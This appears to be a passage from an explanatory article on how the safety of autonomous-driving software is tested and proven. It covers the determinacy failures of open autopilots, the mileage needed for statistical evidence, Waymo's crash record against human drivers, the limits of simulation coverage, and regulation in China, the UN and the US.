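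In another test, LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle that was 35 m from the merging point. When the researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second vehicle did not further limit what LMDrive could safely do. In earlier tests, some autopilots passed a case but failed it after the testers rotated the whole scene on the map.

Testers rely on the autopilot being rational because they cannot test every case. Each test is defined by four numbers: the ego vehicle's distance and speed, and the distances of the other two vehicles. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 combinations. If the autopilot is rational, testers need only the hardest pair of distances for the other vehicles at each ego distance and speed, which leaves 400 tests. If it is not rational, testers can conclude nothing about the other 159,600 combinations from passes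 in those 400.

An inductive proof does not need this premise, because its preservation step covers the easy states too.

### The same state with a different outcome

The Carla autopilot passed a difficult test at a crossing with yield signs. It started 11.05 m before the meeting point at 5 m/s, accelerated, and crossed ahead of the arriving vehicle. At 2.7 m into this run, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. The researchers then started a new test from exactly that situation. This time the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the arriving vehicle.

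Li and colleagues call an autopilot *determinate* if restarting it from any state along a manoeuvre doesn't change how it completes the manoeuvre. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started the test at that speed than when it had already been braking from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m.

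The proofs by Wang and colleagues and by Bozga and Sifakis assume that braking distances are additive, but the measurements contradict this assumption for seven of the eight autopilots. The cause may be the software rather than the brakes, for example stored values that start from zero in each new test. A separate safety controller that always commands full braking might therefore still satisfy the assumption. Otherwise, an engineer would have to add the missing variables to the state before attempting an induction.

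Determinacy would also reduce the number of tests needed. In the example with 400 tests, the tester could run only the 20 that start from the greatest distance, one for each speed, because the car passes through the shorter distances on the way.

### Thirty billion miles

Developers can test a car by letting it drive in ordinary traffic and counting its accidents. This needs no assumption about how the software works, but it may take an enormous distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, which is 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

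If the probability of a fatal accident in an hour is p, and the hours are independent, the probability of none in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1/p and a small p, this is about 37%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a cruder lower bound of e⁻², or 13.5%, which is enough for their argument. A system that causes one fatal accident per billion hours on average therefore has about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without one, and over that time it may look the same as a system that never causes any.

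Thirty billion miles is therefore a minimum. To be 95% confident that the fatality rate is below one per billion hours, a developer needs about three billion hours of driving, or 90 billion miles, without a fatality.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that a change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the count of miles would have to start again, and that miles on empty roads are weak evidence of how a car drives in traffic. Interventions by a safety driver are more frequent than accidents, but counting them on easy roads also reveals little about driving in traffic, and near-accidents may not predict the rare accidents that matter.

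### Waymo's crash record

A developer needs far fewer than 30 billion miles to show that a car crashes less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than 1% of 30 billion. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
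|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts all the crashes it has to report to the US road safety agency NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people don't report all crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, using an estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be about 74%.

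The company did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and outside evidence supports its findings. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Software changes are a weaker objection here than in the argument about 30 billion miles. Waymo's figures pool all its software releases, so they do not measure the current one alone, but the reduction in injury crashes has stayed about the same as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and Waymo's total mileage is now 38 times as large.

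The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating those figures does not show that Waymo drives as well as an attentive, sober person. Waymo says the mileage data needed for that comparison are not available. The method also does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo has not yet driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

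The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. The published figures do not assign fault, so they don't show how many of the 88 involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind.

The open autopilots failed in most of the difficult intersection crossings, but we can infer little about Waymo from these results because it runs different software, which Li and colleagues did not test.

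### Simulated miles and coverage

Simulation can produce billions of miles quickly. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), 肖 (2026) reports that Sifakis dismissed American claims of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles as technically meaningless. For such claims to mean something, a developer would have to relate the simulated miles to real ones and state the weather, the road conditions and the vehicle's configuration.

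Sifakis mainly objects that the field has no *coverage criterion*, a measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour a set of tests has explored. For ordinary software, one such measure is the percentage of lines of code the tests run. Nobody has an equivalent that shows whether tests have covered every dangerous traffic situation, and he argues that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

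Sifakis has an interest in the matter. In June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. Caocao promotes the approach he favours, which splits driving into parts that engineers can check one at a time. But he and his co-authors had already made the technical argument in the 2025 study, and they support it with examples:

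- The ten maps built into the Carla simulator contain only two roundabouts, so a car that follows random routes will rarely meet one.
- Two cars approach a merge at the same steady speed and collide only if both are within 5 m of the merging point at once. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 m, a car that ignores all other traffic passes the test.
- One test generator produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only 4 of the accidents were distinct.
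- Another produced 192 accidents, and the simulated cars around the tested one had caused 151 of them.

Even a very accurate simulator might not show that a driving program is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine one that predicts the accident rate of a given program almost perfectly. A new version of the program then behaves oddly once in a hundred million cases, confusing human drivers and causing a crash. If the simulated drivers do not react to the odd behaviour as people would, the simulator will not predict the crash, even though every earlier check on it was correct.

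The objection applies much less to Waymo's driverless miles. In real traffic, the cars encounter dangerous situations at their natural frequency, so nobody has to list them to estimate an average crash rate. A coverage criterion is necessary for claims about situations too rare to have occurred yet, or cities where the cars have not driven.

### What regulators require

Of the countries Sifakis compares, China has gone furthest towards a binding national standard. Its standard, GB 44721-2026, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced in August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions and may ask a person to take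 over, while a Level 4 system does not rely on a person to do so.

The standard requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout the product's life and to run simulations, field tests and road tests during development. TechNode adds that the final text also covers the driving task itself, communication with users and remote assistance, and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the version published that March, lists checks including conformity tests and an assessment of the manufacturer's *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

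None of these descriptions mentions a formal proof, either as a requirement or as a replacement for tests. A manufacturer could presumably include one in its safety case as evidence that the controller preserves an invariant. The manufacturer would still have to run the tests and would need other evidence for the proof's assumptions about sensors, brakes and other drivers.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, contains a condition much like those in the proofs. If a slower vehicle cuts in and keeps its speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds u/12 + 0.35 seconds, where u is the difference in speed in metres per second. Multiplying by u gives u²/12 + 0.35u, the distance in metres the car needs to lose its excess speed if it takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a difference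 of 10 m/s, this is 11.8 m. An engineer could try to prove that a controller meets this requirement, but under the regulation authorities check it through track tests and an audit of the manufacturer's documents.

In the United States, the NHTSA order behind Waymo's figures requires operators to report crashes, including minor ones, and the agency can investigate. Waymo uses its own safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new software release is ready. Sifakis criticises this reliance on manufacturers' own statistics because there is no clear rule for how a company must demonstrate safety. He prefers China's combination of rules and compliance tests, even if it slows development.
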